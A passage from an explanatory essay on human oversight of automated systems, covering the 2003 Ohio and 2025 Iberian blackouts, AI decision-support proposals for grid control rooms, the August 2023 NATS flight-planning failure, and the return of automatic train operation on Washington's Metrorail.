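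The operators had the authority to cut off 1,500 megawatts of demand, but probably not the means to do it quickly. FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers remotely, and its emergency plan, written mainly for energy shortages, required calling out staff to switch off groups of customers. It also had no system for shedding load automatically when voltage fell. The investigation report does not include an estimate of how long the cut would have taken. If it took 30 minutes, the operators had to decide by about 15:36, nine minutes before the supervisor's warning, but if it took five, they could have waited until 16:01. Better information would have helped in either case, but if switching was slow, they would have needed it before the situation looked desperate.

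Operators would also have had to accept the blame for deliberately causing a blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. Such protection matters because an operator who waits for proof that a cascade is coming will usually act too late.

Meanwhile, AEP and its reliability coordinator, PJM, were working on a plan to take 350 megawatts off an overloaded line by reducing power trades. This normally takes 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the line disconnected while they were still discussing it. The investigators later used a calculation tool that had been available that afternoon and found that most of the power on the line was serving local demand. Reducing trades would therefore have barely relieved the line, and only substantial load shedding would have worked.

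Once Sammis–Star disconnected, people could no longer stop the cascade. No short circuit had occurred on that line. Its relay calculated the line's apparent impedance by dividing the voltage by the current, and a low result normally indicates a short circuit. In the simulation of conditions just before the failure, the voltage at one end was 90.8% of normal and the current was 120% of the line's rating:

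0.908 / 1.20 ≈ 0.76

The apparent impedance was therefore about a quarter lower than it would have been at normal voltage and full rated current. The relay treated this as a distant short circuit and disconnected the line, as it was designed to do. Relays elsewhere then did the same. About seven minutes later, more than 508 generating units had shut down and the blackout covered an area with roughly 50 million people. The relays protected individual lines and generators from damage but, in doing so, spread the blackout. The investigators thought that automatic load shedding based on low voltage might have cut demand soon enough to limit or prevent the later overloads.

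### Certificates and emergency training

All the FirstEnergy and MISO operators involved held certificates from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that set reliability standards. The certification exam covered basic operations and policy but offered little insight into emergencies. FirstEnergy otherwise relied on experience at work, but its operators had never faced a major disturbance or trained on a simulator. A certificate, even combined with years on the job, was therefore weak evidence that someone could recognise a failing grid.

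In February 2004 NERC required at least five days of emergency training and drills a year for everyone who operated the high-voltage grid or monitored its reliability in real time. The drills had to use realistic simulations, and staff had to complete the first five days by the end of June. That is about 2% of a working year, but it was a big improvement for people who had never practised a major emergency.

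The task force recommended that training cover software failures as well as grid failures, so that operators, computer staff and supervisors could all recognise abnormal behaviour in automated systems. It also asked NERC to commission an independent review of training and certification. These were sensible responses to the events in Ohio, where operators trusted an alarm system that had failed and technicians restarted a server without knowing what the operators needed from it.

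NERC's standards were voluntary in 2003, and the task force's first recommendation was to make them compulsory, with penalties. The US Congress did so through the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Compulsory standards help with tasks an auditor can check, such as cutting trees and holding drills. It is harder to check whether an operator will take a call from a worried power station worker seriously when the screen looks normal.

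### 28 April 2025: a minute from normal to collapse

The Iberian blackout also began with a voltage problem, but this time the voltage was too high. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), published by the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind and the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts, led by two people from grid operators in unaffected countries, investigated it.

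Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a timeline from the panel's final report. Power and voltage on the grid oscillated between 12:03 and 12:08, and again between 12:19 and 12:22. To counter this, operators in Spain and France reduced Spanish exports and reconnected lines inside Spain. This damped the oscillations, but the voltage rose because the lines now carried less power.

They had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. Operators switched these reactors in and out by hand. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Voltages had by then settled below 420 kilovolts, the upper end of the normal European range, so they looked acceptable.

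Then the voltage began to climb. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage. A hypothetical plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 while producing 50. So when output fell, the plants absorbed less reactive power just as the grid needed them to absorb more.

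At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The plants behind it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose again. Another 727 megawatts of generation disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts more in the next two seconds. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco, and the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal were collapsing.

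### What people could have done, and what automation could have added

The operators had no realistic way to intervene during that last minute. To connect more reactors, someone had to choose which ones to use and switch them on. If this took one minute, they would have had to begin by 12:31:57 to finish before the Granada failure, and that was three seconds before the rapid rise started.

Operators had more time between 12:22, when the second oscillation ended, and 12:32. An unusually cautious operator could have used those ten minutes to reconnect reactors. But the voltage was within limits, and another oscillation might have pushed it down again. Operators also lacked a real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. Several large conventional power stations did not control voltage as well as they should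 have, so the grid had a smaller safety margin than operators could easily see. Blaming them for not reconnecting the reactors would mean expecting them to foresee a kind of blackout that had never happened before.

The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. An automatic controller could have supplied some of this reserve by connecting the idle reactors as soon as the voltage rose. It would have had 57 seconds from 12:32:00 until the first large disconnection. It could also have disconnected reactors during the oscillations and reconnected them afterwards, without waiting for a person to finish other work.

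Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, disputed how much reactors could have done. It argued that its reactors and capacitors had worked correctly, but that these static devices could not replace the continuous voltage control that generators were supposed to provide. This is partly right, because a reactor is either on or off, whereas a generator with suitable controls can adjust gradually as the voltage changes. But reactors may still provide enough margin to prevent a cascade, and the panel included manual switching among the causes.

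After the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) said the panel had found no cause attributable to the company, but the panel did not assign legal responsibility to anyone. The company followed its procedures, but one of them was to switch reactors by hand.

Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended that grid operators control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports a more cautious recommendation, that operators analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. Some caution is reasonable, since badly coordinated controllers could switch too many reactors at once. The panel also wanted generators to respond directly to voltage wherever possible, which would reduce the need for switching.

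Automatic voltage control would not have fixed every weakness. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Spanish rules also left no safety margin for some generators, because the grid was allowed to reach 435 kilovolts at times and those generators only had to stay connected up to that level.

People could have dealt with these problems months earlier. According to Enlit, the supply of reactive power in Spain had differed from what was expected on earlier occasions. An engineer who investigated one of those differences, or tested a plant's protection settings, could have done more to prevent the blackout than the most alert operator on duty that day.

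### An hour in Ohio and a minute in Spain

The table compares the time available in the two blackouts, measured from the first line failure in Ohio and from the start of the rapid voltage rise in Spain.

| | Ohio, 2003 | Spain, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trouble begins | 15:05:41 | 12:32:00 |
| Cascade begins | 16:05:57 | 12:32:57 |
| Time to act | 60 minutes | 57 seconds |
| Voltage | Too low | Too high |
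| Main remedy | Cut off customers | Absorb more reactive power |
| Longest outages | 4 days in parts of the United States | 16 hours in parts of Spain |

Human oversight could have worked in Ohio, because an hour is enough time for a person to question a reading, call a neighbouring control room and choose a remedy. People at AEP and the Perry plant had already noticed the trouble and phoned about it. In Spain, operators could have helped only before 12:32. After that, only equipment already programmed correctly could have acted in time.

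Automation has to suit the problem as well as act quickly. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers, worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, but engineers had designed it mainly for shortages of generation, which lower the frequency. In 2003, shedding load would have raised a dangerously low voltage and relieved overloaded lines. In 2025 the voltage was already too high, and lighter loads on the lines tend to raise it further, so an operator who shed load because it would have helped in 2003 might have made matters worse.

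Once the power was out, human operators were again indispensable. Restoring a grid means starting power stations without outside electricity, building small working networks around them, and joining those networks together. In Spain, several attempts to do this failed, including in Galicia and Andalucía, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Rooftop solar panels that operators could not control made the small networks unstable, and some voice communication systems at power stations and local network companies failed.

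The panel therefore recommended holding two kinds of exercise at least once every three years: realistic tests of starting from a blackout, and joint restoration exercises for grid operators, local network companies and large users. It also recommended regular joint drills of the emergency plans. Three years is a long interval for a skill that staff hardly ever use, and someone who joined just after an exercise could work for nearly three years before taking part in one. Each company could run its own simulator sessions between these exercises, although they would give staff less practice in coordinating with other organisations.

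Simulators also cannot reproduce unknown faults, as Bainbridge noted. Before April 2025, trainers had little reason to rehearse a cascade caused by high voltage, because none had ever blacked out a European grid. To teach the general strategies she recommended, an exercise could give operators a false reading, have a neighbouring grid operator call with the correct one, and measure how long they take to identify the right one.

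### AI advice in the control room

An AI assistant could help operators find a remedy before the deadline for a decision, a task that doesn't require the speed of a relay. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid.

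GridOptions searches for several good but different solutions and weighs them against more than one goal. It shows the operator evidence for and against each option instead of giving a single recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to keep operators from trusting the software too much or ignoring it altogether. The approach suits the job because an operator may know that a field crew is delayed or that a neighbouring company is in trouble. But comparing several options takes time, which may be a disadvantage when the deadline is close.

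The paper comes from AI4REALNET, a research project with European Union and Swiss funding that covers power grids, railways and air traffic. Its participants include the grid operators TenneT and RTE, which know the work well but also have an interest in AI tools succeeding.

In the project's account, people and AI reach a decision by alternating between exploration and validation. One proposes an action and the other checks it against the system's limits and aims. For the grid, Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines and learns from the operator's feedback. For example, the operator might reject a plan because a storm is approaching a line it relies on.

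The project also wants the AI to help operators learn. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list four ways to do this:

- Transparency: the assistant explains its advice in a form the operator can interpret.
- Exploration: the operator uses the assistant to investigate how the grid works.
- Animation: the assistant requires the operator to think or contribute, perhaps by asking for a solution before showing its own.
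- Mirroring: the assistant shows operators patterns in their own decisions, such as a habit of changing power stations' output when switching a line would be cheaper.

Animation seems the most promising protection against deskilling, because it makes the operator solve part of the problem, but it is also the easiest to drop on a busy shift. Operator feedback has the same weakness as K-water's dosing records, because the assistant will learn little from it once operators mostly accept its suggestions.

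The framework includes a regulatory officer who checks that decisions comply with the required standards. This could work for plans made a day ahead, but not for decisions due in five minutes. For those decisions, someone would have to approve the assistant's limits in advance and review what it did afterwards.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe an earlier proposal in which the AI raises an alarm in advance when its confidence in its next action is low. This addresses the out-of-the-loop problem by giving the operator time to understand the situation before taking over. The alarm works only if the software can detect when it is likely to fail, which is hardest in situations unlike its training data.

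Both AI4REALNET papers are conceptual, so they cannot show whether experienced operators make better decisions with an assistant. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that real-world examples of people and AI learning from each other are still limited. A company has installed GridOptions, which shows that such a tool can be introduced into a control room, but not that it prevents overloads.

The 2003 blackout suggests where an assistant might help most. FirstEnergy's measurements remained correct all afternoon, so software on a separate computer could have detected that three lines were no longer carrying power. It could also have shown AEP and PJM within minutes that reducing trades would barely relieve the overload. But it would have needed a correct model of the whole region, and one line outage missing from MISO's model was enough to disable its analysis. In Spain, an assistant could have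 warned operators before 12:32 that the reactive power reserve was small, provided generators reported what they were actually supplying. Once the voltage began to climb, any advice would have reached the operators too late.

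## The British air traffic failure of August 2023: reaching the engineers who could fix it

On 28 August 2023, engineers at NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the United Kingdom, had about four hours to act, compared with an hour for the grid operators in Ohio and a minute for those in Spain. The software that processes flight plans stopped at 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, when NATS had enough stored flight data to last until 12:32. The engineers first spoke to the manufacturer at 12:39 and had a remedy about 20 minutes later. By then NATS had restricted flights across the whole country, and the failure eventually disrupted more than 700,000 passengers.

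The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, appointed an independent panel to investigate. In November 2024, the CAA published the panel's findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*, together with NATS's own investigation, which gives more detail on what the engineers did.

### One flight plan stops two computers

Airlines file a plan for each flight through controlled airspace, giving the aircraft's type, speed and route. In Europe the plan goes to Eurocontrol, which manages the flow of air traffic across the continent. Eurocontrol converts the plan to a European format, adds extra waypoints (named points along the route) and sends it to each country concerned. In Britain, a message switch called AMS-UK passes it to the program FPRSA-R, which extracts the British part of the route. Another system displays that part to the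 controllers. FPRSA-R is conventional software, not AI, and typically handles 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times.

At 08:32 it received the plan for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. NATS describes what the program did next:

1. It found the point where the flight would enter British airspace, a waypoint called APSOV.
2. It identified the exit point, SITET, and looked for it in the airline's original plan. SITET was not there, because Eurocontrol had added it.
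3. It tried the next waypoint, ETRAT, which was also missing from the original plan.
4. It tried the one after that, DVL, which stands for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain a DVL, but this one was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

The program now had a flight that left British airspace before entering it. It could not process this, so it disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

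More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another, but the failure required six conditions to coincide. FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million flight plans without all six occurring together. The fault was therefore very rare per flight, but the system processed that many plans in only five years.

### Why the software stopped

Controllers rely on flight data to keep aircraft apart, so a wrong route can be more dangerous than a missing one. NATS argued that the program could not determine whether the error affected one flight plan or many. If it had skipped the plan, it might have sent controllers bad data. When it stopped, it set off an alarm, and an engineer had to investigate.

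The panel agreed that safety came first, but thought the system should have quarantined the flight plan. Frequentis Comsoft, the manufacturer, said it had left out a quarantine because later messages can update earlier ones, so losing the first can corrupt the rest. It accepted, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a plan that had just stopped the main system.

The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed but ran the same software, so it protected NATS against a broken computer but not against a programming error. As with the over-tightened bolts at the Maeslant barrier, one mistake affected every copy, and a flight plan that stopped the primary system would also stop the backup.

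NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate waypoints and described in a design document how to handle them, but the manufacturer's programmers missed that logic. The original 2018 software did contain a different safeguard, which NATS did not know about. In June 2024 NATS's senior engineer for the system rebuilt the 2018 version in a simulator and ran the French Bee flight plan through it. The old program detected that the route made no sense, set the plan aside for staff to process by hand, and kept running.

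Frequentis Comsoft had lost this check when it rewrote much of the code in 2021. NATS tested the new version on more than 400,000 flight plans, but none of them met all six conditions. NATS did not know the check existed, so it could not have asked its supplier to keep it. The Dutch barrier managers depend on their software suppliers in much the same way.

### Four levels of engineers

NATS has four levels of engineering support. Each knows more than the one before about fewer systems, and is harder to reach.

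| Level | When NATS reached them | What they knew | What they lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: engineers on site day and night | Immediately | First response for 50 to 60 systems | Detailed knowledge of FPRSA-R |
| 2: specialist on call at home | 09:06 by phone, 11:47 on site | About five systems in more depth | Where AMS-UK was holding the faulty plan |
| 3: design expert, not on call | 11:53 | FPRSA-R in great detail | The meaning of the error message |
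| 4: manufacturer | 12:39 | How FPRSA-R and AMS-UK worked together | The reason the plan caused an error, which the repair did not require |

The Level 1 engineers ran their checks and restarted the software at 08:59, but this did not fix the fault. At 09:06 they phoned the Level 2 engineer, who guided them through more advanced procedures remotely. By 10:12 they had tried all of these. The next step was a full restart, which included switching off the hardware. This could not be done remotely, and the Level 1 engineers were not qualified to do it alone, so the Level 2 engineer set off for the control centre at Swanwick in Hampshire. The journey took about an hour and a half in heavy traffic, and the restarts that followed also failed.

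They failed because of the way AMS-UK held its messages. Its operator had followed the procedure and set up a pause queue, which holds new messages until somebody releases them. But the French Bee plan was already in the pending queue, which sends its messages automatically whenever there is a connection. AMS-UK deletes a message from that queue only when FPRSA-R confirms it has been processed. FPRSA-R kept shutting down before it could confirm the plan, so it received the same plan again every time the engineers reconnected the two systems. According to NATS, staff believed AMS-UK was sending nothing. They therefore ruled out a single bad flight plan and looked for a more complex fault inside FPRSA-R.

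At 10:58 the incident team discussed calling the Level 3 engineer, but they did not do so until 11:53. The engineer found an unfamiliar error message in the detailed logs and contacted Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both systems. Its engineers saw from the logs that one message kept arriving, and in a second call, with the AMS-UK operator, they discovered the pending messages. At 12:58 they told the operator to move these messages into a separate queue.

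Restoring the service took another hour and a half. One delay came from a server that rejected the Level 2 engineer's correct password because the password database was on the other server. After tests and safety checks, automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

Most of the missing knowledge was explicit or could easily have been made so. A sentence or two is enough to explain the difference between the queues, and within a week NATS had written a recovery instruction and trained its technical operators to use it. The case therefore resembles the unwritten hydrant sequence at the American water utility more than the judgement of the Dutch barrier designers. But someone had to realise that the explanation was worth writing down. NATS found that its documents and expertise mostly covered individual systems, while complex faults often arise where systems connect.

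### Calling the manufacturer earlier

NATS calculated that if the Level 2 engineer had not had to travel, and everything else had taken as long as it did, the solution would have come at about 11:23, too late to change the 10:45 decision to restrict flights.

But the engineers did not have to go through the levels one at a time. The system was working again 108 minutes after the first call to the manufacturer. At the same pace, if the call had been made at 10:12, when the remote options ran out, the system would have been working by noon, half an hour before the severe restrictions began. With a call at 09:06, it would have been working by 10:54, just before any restrictions took effect. These times are optimistic, because the NATS engineers' earlier work helped the manufacturer rule out several causes. Even so, calling the manufacturer sooner would probably have saved more time than having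 the specialist on site.

Several things delayed the call. The procedures set no time limits for escalation, and no single person was in charge of the whole incident. People suggested calling the design expert or the manufacturer, but the team was absorbed in trying to solve the problem. NATS also had no single document that listed its support contracts and how to reach each supplier.

NATS did not want its engineers to call the supplier as standard for every fault. It warned that the supplier might become less responsive, and that its own engineers would lose experience and confidence. Deskilling is a real risk, but a time limit would largely address it. For example, the engineers could work alone for the first 45 minutes, then call the supplier while they continued.

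### Sixty flight plans an hour

The controllers still had their radar and radios, and their flight data system held plans for the next four hours. But these plans became less accurate as airlines changed routes, heights and departure times. Staff had to enter the changes by hand.

Staff could enter flight plans at seven terminals at Swanwick, which together could handle about 60 plans an hour, or roughly 8% of the normal busy rate. They had to translate the data from one format to another, and all of it arrived on a single printer. NATS's other control centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but staff there had not learned to enter complete plans.

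Staff therefore concentrated on aircraft already in the air, and NATS limited departures to keep the workload manageable. From 11:00 it allowed 360 flights an hour across British airspace, from 12:30 only 60, and from 13:00 only 30. It began to ease the limits at 15:24 and removed the last of them at 18:03.

Actual traffic was heavier than these limits suggest because they did not apply to aircraft already flying or to departures from outside the European region. Staff also picked out 365 flights that could safely leave despite the restrictions, using their knowledge of the controllers' workload and of which aircraft were ready. NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure, which supports its view that the manual fallback worked as a safety measure.

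It could not maintain the service. NATS counted 5,592 flights that day, about a quarter fewer than the 7,536 it had forecast. The failure delayed the departure of about 575 of them by nearly two hours on average. The CAA estimates that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of more than three hours about 95,000, and shorter delays at least 300,000. Some travellers did not get home until the end of the week. The panel put the total cost at £75–100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets.

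The panel asked whether NATS could expand the manual fallback. NATS replied that processing 80% as many plans as the software would take about 200 extra staff, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, and cost £10.75 million a year. The panel accepted that the expansion was not justified. On cost alone the decision is closer than it looks, because one such failure every five years would cost an average of £15–20 million a year. But the extra staff would help with only one kind of failure, and NATS expected them to make more data errors, which could endanger flights. They would also have had little real work in the five years before August 2023, so they would have needed constant practice to stay fast and accurate.

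### Keeping specialists on site and in practice

NATS plans its engineers' shifts around engineering work, not air traffic. It schedules no specialist maintenance on public holidays, so the Level 2 engineers are on call at home. Airlines and airports told the panel that this holiday was one of the busiest days of the year for passengers, and NATS answered that every summer day is very busy.

NATS said it would need 102 more staff, at a cost of £11.5–16.9 million a year, to keep Level 2 engineers on site at both centres at all times. It also pointed out that its current specialists gain their expertise by working on system projects. Extra engineers employed mainly to wait for faults would not get that experience, so Bainbridge's argument about operators applies to repair staff too.

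The panel accepted that permanent cover might not be worth the money, but recommended matching on-site expertise to the volume of air traffic, especially in summer. NATS could reduce the practice problem by giving engineers on those shifts project work in a test environment, where they would learn without touching the live systems.

Because the systems were reliable, engineers had also had few real faults to learn from. NATS found that its technical teams had little experience of unusual events and not all of them received the same emergency training as controllers. It began preparing joint exercises for engineers, controllers and other staff.

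### What NATS changed

NATS installed a permanent software fix on the night of 18–19 September 2023. That December it updated its operating manual's section on FPRSA-R and AMS-UK. It also began reviewing its supplier agreements and defining when staff should escalate a fault. Its investigation recommended considering a single incident manager for future failures.

NATS classed the finding about documentation as minor, while the panel classed it as major. NATS has about 270 systems, which change so often that it considered an up-to-date map of all their connections "effectively impossible". It proposed instead to look for technology that could draw the relevant part of the map during an incident. The panel's view is more convincing, since the engineers that morning needed only a clear description of how two of the systems exchanged messages.

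The panel made 34 recommendations. Besides the one on engineers' shifts, it asked NATS to review its fallback arrangements, its software checks and its use of identical software in backups. It also wanted the whole industry to rehearse major incidents regularly. A report on the December 2014 NATS failure had already criticised the lack of planning for them. NATS admitted that it could not readily show whether it had acted on the lessons of past incidents.

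The CAA has since followed up the recommendations. In July 2025 the minister, Kane, welcomed the progress that the CAA, NATS, airlines and airports had made (*NATS technical failure of August 2023*, 2025). By March 2026 they had completed 32 of the 34 recommendations or made them part of normal practice, and the other two remained open pending more evidence from NATS (Transport Committee, *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport*, 2026). This count is only a rough guide to what has changed. For example, NATS could "reconsider" its shift arrangements, as recommended, without putting another engineer on site.

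A larger loss of expertise may be coming. NATS plans in 2030 to replace both FPRSA-R and the older system that passes flight data to controllers, having earlier aimed to do so in the 2000s and then by 2015. The CAA panel understood that by 2030 effectively all the staff who know how to keep the present systems going will have retired. If the project slips again, NATS will have to run the old systems without those staff. Training successors now would be prudent, even though their knowledge will become largely obsolete if the replacement arrives on time.

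### Specifying oversight for AI tools

FPRSA-R stopped when it produced an impossible route. An AI tool may produce a plausible but wrong answer and carry on, so it needs people to check its output as well as a standby team. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for specifying who does this work and applies it to air traffic control as one of four test cases.

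The template divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight means checking individual outputs and overriding them before they cause harm. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns over time and retraining or redesigning the system. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. If an AI tool suggested routes, for example, a controller could reject one, a supervisor could stop using the tool for the rest of the shift, and engineers could study several weeks of rejected suggestions. For each layer, the organisation records what people monitor, how they assess risks, what they may decide and how they can intervene.

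Gaube and colleagues add that, for this to work, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the skill and authority to act, and an action they can take in the time available. NATS's engineers lacked several of these in August 2023. The FPRSA-R log showed that something had gone wrong but did not identify the flight plan. The messages in the pending queue were available to anyone who knew to look for them. The Level 3 engineer knew FPRSA-R better than anyone else at NATS, but only Level 1 and 2 engineers could change live systems.

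The template asks for escalation procedures, which would have helped NATS if they had included a time limit and the manufacturer's phone number. In the trial on hiring software, the template revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues tested whether the template was practical and helped people think through their arrangements, but not whether it led to faster or better interventions.

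## Metro trains: automatic driving in Washington and driverless lines in Paris

NATS's engineers had hours to find the fault, but a person monitoring an automatic metro train may have only a few seconds to prevent a crash. Washington keeps an operator in the cab to monitor the automatic driving. Paris rebuilt Line 1, its oldest metro line, to run without drivers.

### Which tasks move at each grade

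Railway engineers sort metro lines into five grades of automation, according to the tasks that staff on the train still perform.

| Grade | Driving and stopping | Doors and departure | Emergencies on the train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver or other staff | Driver or other staff |
| 1 | Driver, with software that can brake | Driver or other staff | Driver or other staff |
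| 2 | Software, with a driver in the cab | Driver, sometimes with automatic doors | Driver |
| 3 | Software | Attendant on board | Attendant |
| 4 | Software | Software | Control room, and staff sent to the train |

*Rail Operations and Safety Update* (2024), a presentation by Washington's transit authority, WMATA, distinguishes two kinds of software. Automatic train protection keeps trains apart and limits their speed, whether a person or a computer is driving. Automatic train operation accelerates and brakes the train and stops it at the platform.

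At grade 2, drivers remain responsible for the train but lose most of their driving practice. At grade 3, nobody has to watch the track, so the owner must keep people off it or detect them. London's Docklands Light Railway works this way, and its attendants look after the doors and passengers. At grade 4, the control room also takes over the attendant's work, and a stranded train has to wait for help.

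### Fort Totten, 22 June 2009

Washington's Metrorail opened in 1976 with automatic driving, according to WMATA's *Metro and Automatic Train Operation (ATO)*. The system detected trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal through a section of rail. A train's wheels short-circuit the signal, and the equipment registers the section as occupied when the signal doesn't reach the receiver.

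Near Fort Totten station, a faulty circuit produced a false signal that looked like the real one, so the equipment registered the section as empty when a train was in it. According to the federal accident investigators' report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (NTSB, 2010), the circuit had missed almost every train for five days. An undetected train got no speed command and started to brake, but a fast one could roll into the next section, where the system detected it again.

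On 22 June, train 214 slowly entered the section behind another train and stopped there. Train 112, which was driving itself, had also stopped further back. At 16:57:20 the system gave train 112 permission to travel at 55 mph, and it accelerated towards train 214, which the system could no longer detect. The two trains collided about 48 seconds later. The collision killed the operator of train 112 and eight passengers.

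The operator of train 112 had pressed the emergency brake, but too late. The investigators found that a curve and a fence hid the stopped train until it was 1,180 feet (360 metres) away, and that its whole rear came into view only at 470 feet. Braking at 470 feet would still have led to a collision at about 24 mph, and braking three seconds later to one at 44 mph.

These figures imply that the train needed roughly 600 feet to stop from 55 mph. After the operator first partly saw the other train, she had about seven seconds to brake in time to avoid the collision. She had to recognise that the train ahead was stationary and that the system, which had correctly stopped her own train a minute earlier, was now failing. The NTSB cited research showing that people tend to miss failures in automation they have found dependable. It concluded that she could not have stopped in time once the other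 train was in full view.

It is unclear whether a manual driver would have done better. The operator of train 214 was driving by hand, against the rules, because he didn't trust the computer to stop correctly at platforms. He entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45, because he expected to have to stop. A similarly cautious driver in train 112 might have had time to brake. But his low speed was also why train 214 stopped inside the faulty section instead of rolling through it.

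Controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger either. Their system produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or nearly one a minute, and cleared each alarm from the screen without anyone having to acknowledge it.

Technicians had the best chance to prevent the accident. After two near-collisions in 2005, WMATA had developed a better test for track circuits and issued written instructions for it, but had not taught it to the technicians who needed it. None of those whom the investigators interviewed knew the procedure. Crews had recently replaced a component of the Fort Totten circuit, and the test would have prevented the accident by revealing that the circuit was failing to detect trains. One technician said that such replacements regularly caused trouble and that there was no procedure for adjusting the new parts.

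### The manual years

After the collision, WMATA ordered operators to drive every train by hand. In April 2015 it brought back automatic driving for eight-car trains on the Red Line, as Mass Transit had announced in *Metro to Return Red Line to ATO Operation* (2015), but this partial return did not last. Ten years after the crash, Tuss reported in *No Timetable to Return to Automated Operation 10 Years After Metro Crash* that the agency was in no hurry to try again.

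Some operators missed having automatic driving. *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024), a report by the system's regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), describes two who used it illegally. One switched it on in March 2023 out of curiosity, and admitted using it on an earlier trip "to rest my hands". The train failed to detect the signal that should have made it stop at Innovation Center station, and the operator, who had been eating during the trip, reacted too slowly to prevent it from overrunning the platform by a car and a half. The control room's screen showed that the train was in automatic mode, but the controllers didn't notice.

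Manual drivers also depend on software to catch their mistakes. According to WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection Safety Event at Addison Road Station* (2025), one operator drove a passenger train the length of the Blue Line in November 2024 without noticing that its automatic protection was switched off, and a second operator then began the return trip without noticing either.

### What changed when the computer drove again

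WMATA restored automatic driving on the Red Line on 15 December 2024, on the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025, and on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines on 15 June 2025. The Green Line was due to start in April, but the regulator refused permission because too many Red Line trains were overshooting their stations, as reported in Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* (2025).

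The overrun figures support the regulator's concern. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) lists 212 overruns on the automatic Red Line by 5 April, against 90 on the five manual lines combined. The Red Line figure amounts to one overrun in about 3,200 automatic stops. WMATA also says its trains make 1.15 million stops a month, which implies very roughly one overrun in 40,000 manual stops. On this estimate, trains overran about ten times as often under automatic control as under manual control.

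The Red Line's overruns fell from 84 in the first month to 46 in the third, but the total rose as automatic driving spread. WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) reports 538 overruns from January to late October 2025, compared with 111 in the same months of 2024. The increase may have been smaller, because WMSC had earlier counted 155 by 1 October 2024. In June 2026, WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reported an average of 7.5 overruns a day, about four times the 2025 rate. WMATA does not explain how it counted them, so the figure may include smaller overruns.

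WMATA argues that comparable metros don't treat overruns as safety events. But one of the metros it cites runs mostly eight-car trains at ten-car platforms, while Washington's eight-car trains fill the platform. WMSC (2026) warns in its annual report that an overrunning train could hit track workers and that passengers might be unable to escape onto the platform in an emergency.

Automatic driving has done much better at red signals. WMATA reports that no train in automatic mode passed one between 15 June 2025 and June 2026. Overall, however, red signal overruns have not fallen. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at West Falls Church Yard* (2026) gives 14 for 2024 and 11 for 2025. A later report, WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026), gives 12 for 2025 and 11 for the first half of 2026 alone. People still drive trains in rail yards and operate maintenance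 vehicles. Maintenance vehicles accounted for 23 of the 42 overruns discussed in WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Events* (2025).

The average trip has shortened from 25 minutes to 23.5, and operating costs have fallen from $13.25 to $12.38 per mile. Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* reports a saving of eight minutes from end to end on the Red Line. But WMATA also raised speed limits and made the doors open automatically. In its 2024 forecast for the Red Line, it attributed 3.9 minutes of a 7.4-minute saving to automatic driving, 2.2 to higher speeds and 1.3 to the doors. Automatic driving therefore probably accounts for only about half of the gain.

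### How Washington's operators stay in practice

Operators still drive by hand when trains in both directions share one track, when people are working on the line, in severe weather, and in yards. They get some practice this way, but much of it comes in difficult conditions. An operator who hasn't driven manually through a station for weeks may have to do so on wet rails. Bainbridge's advice that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift would suit this job well, because the protection software stays on while they practise.

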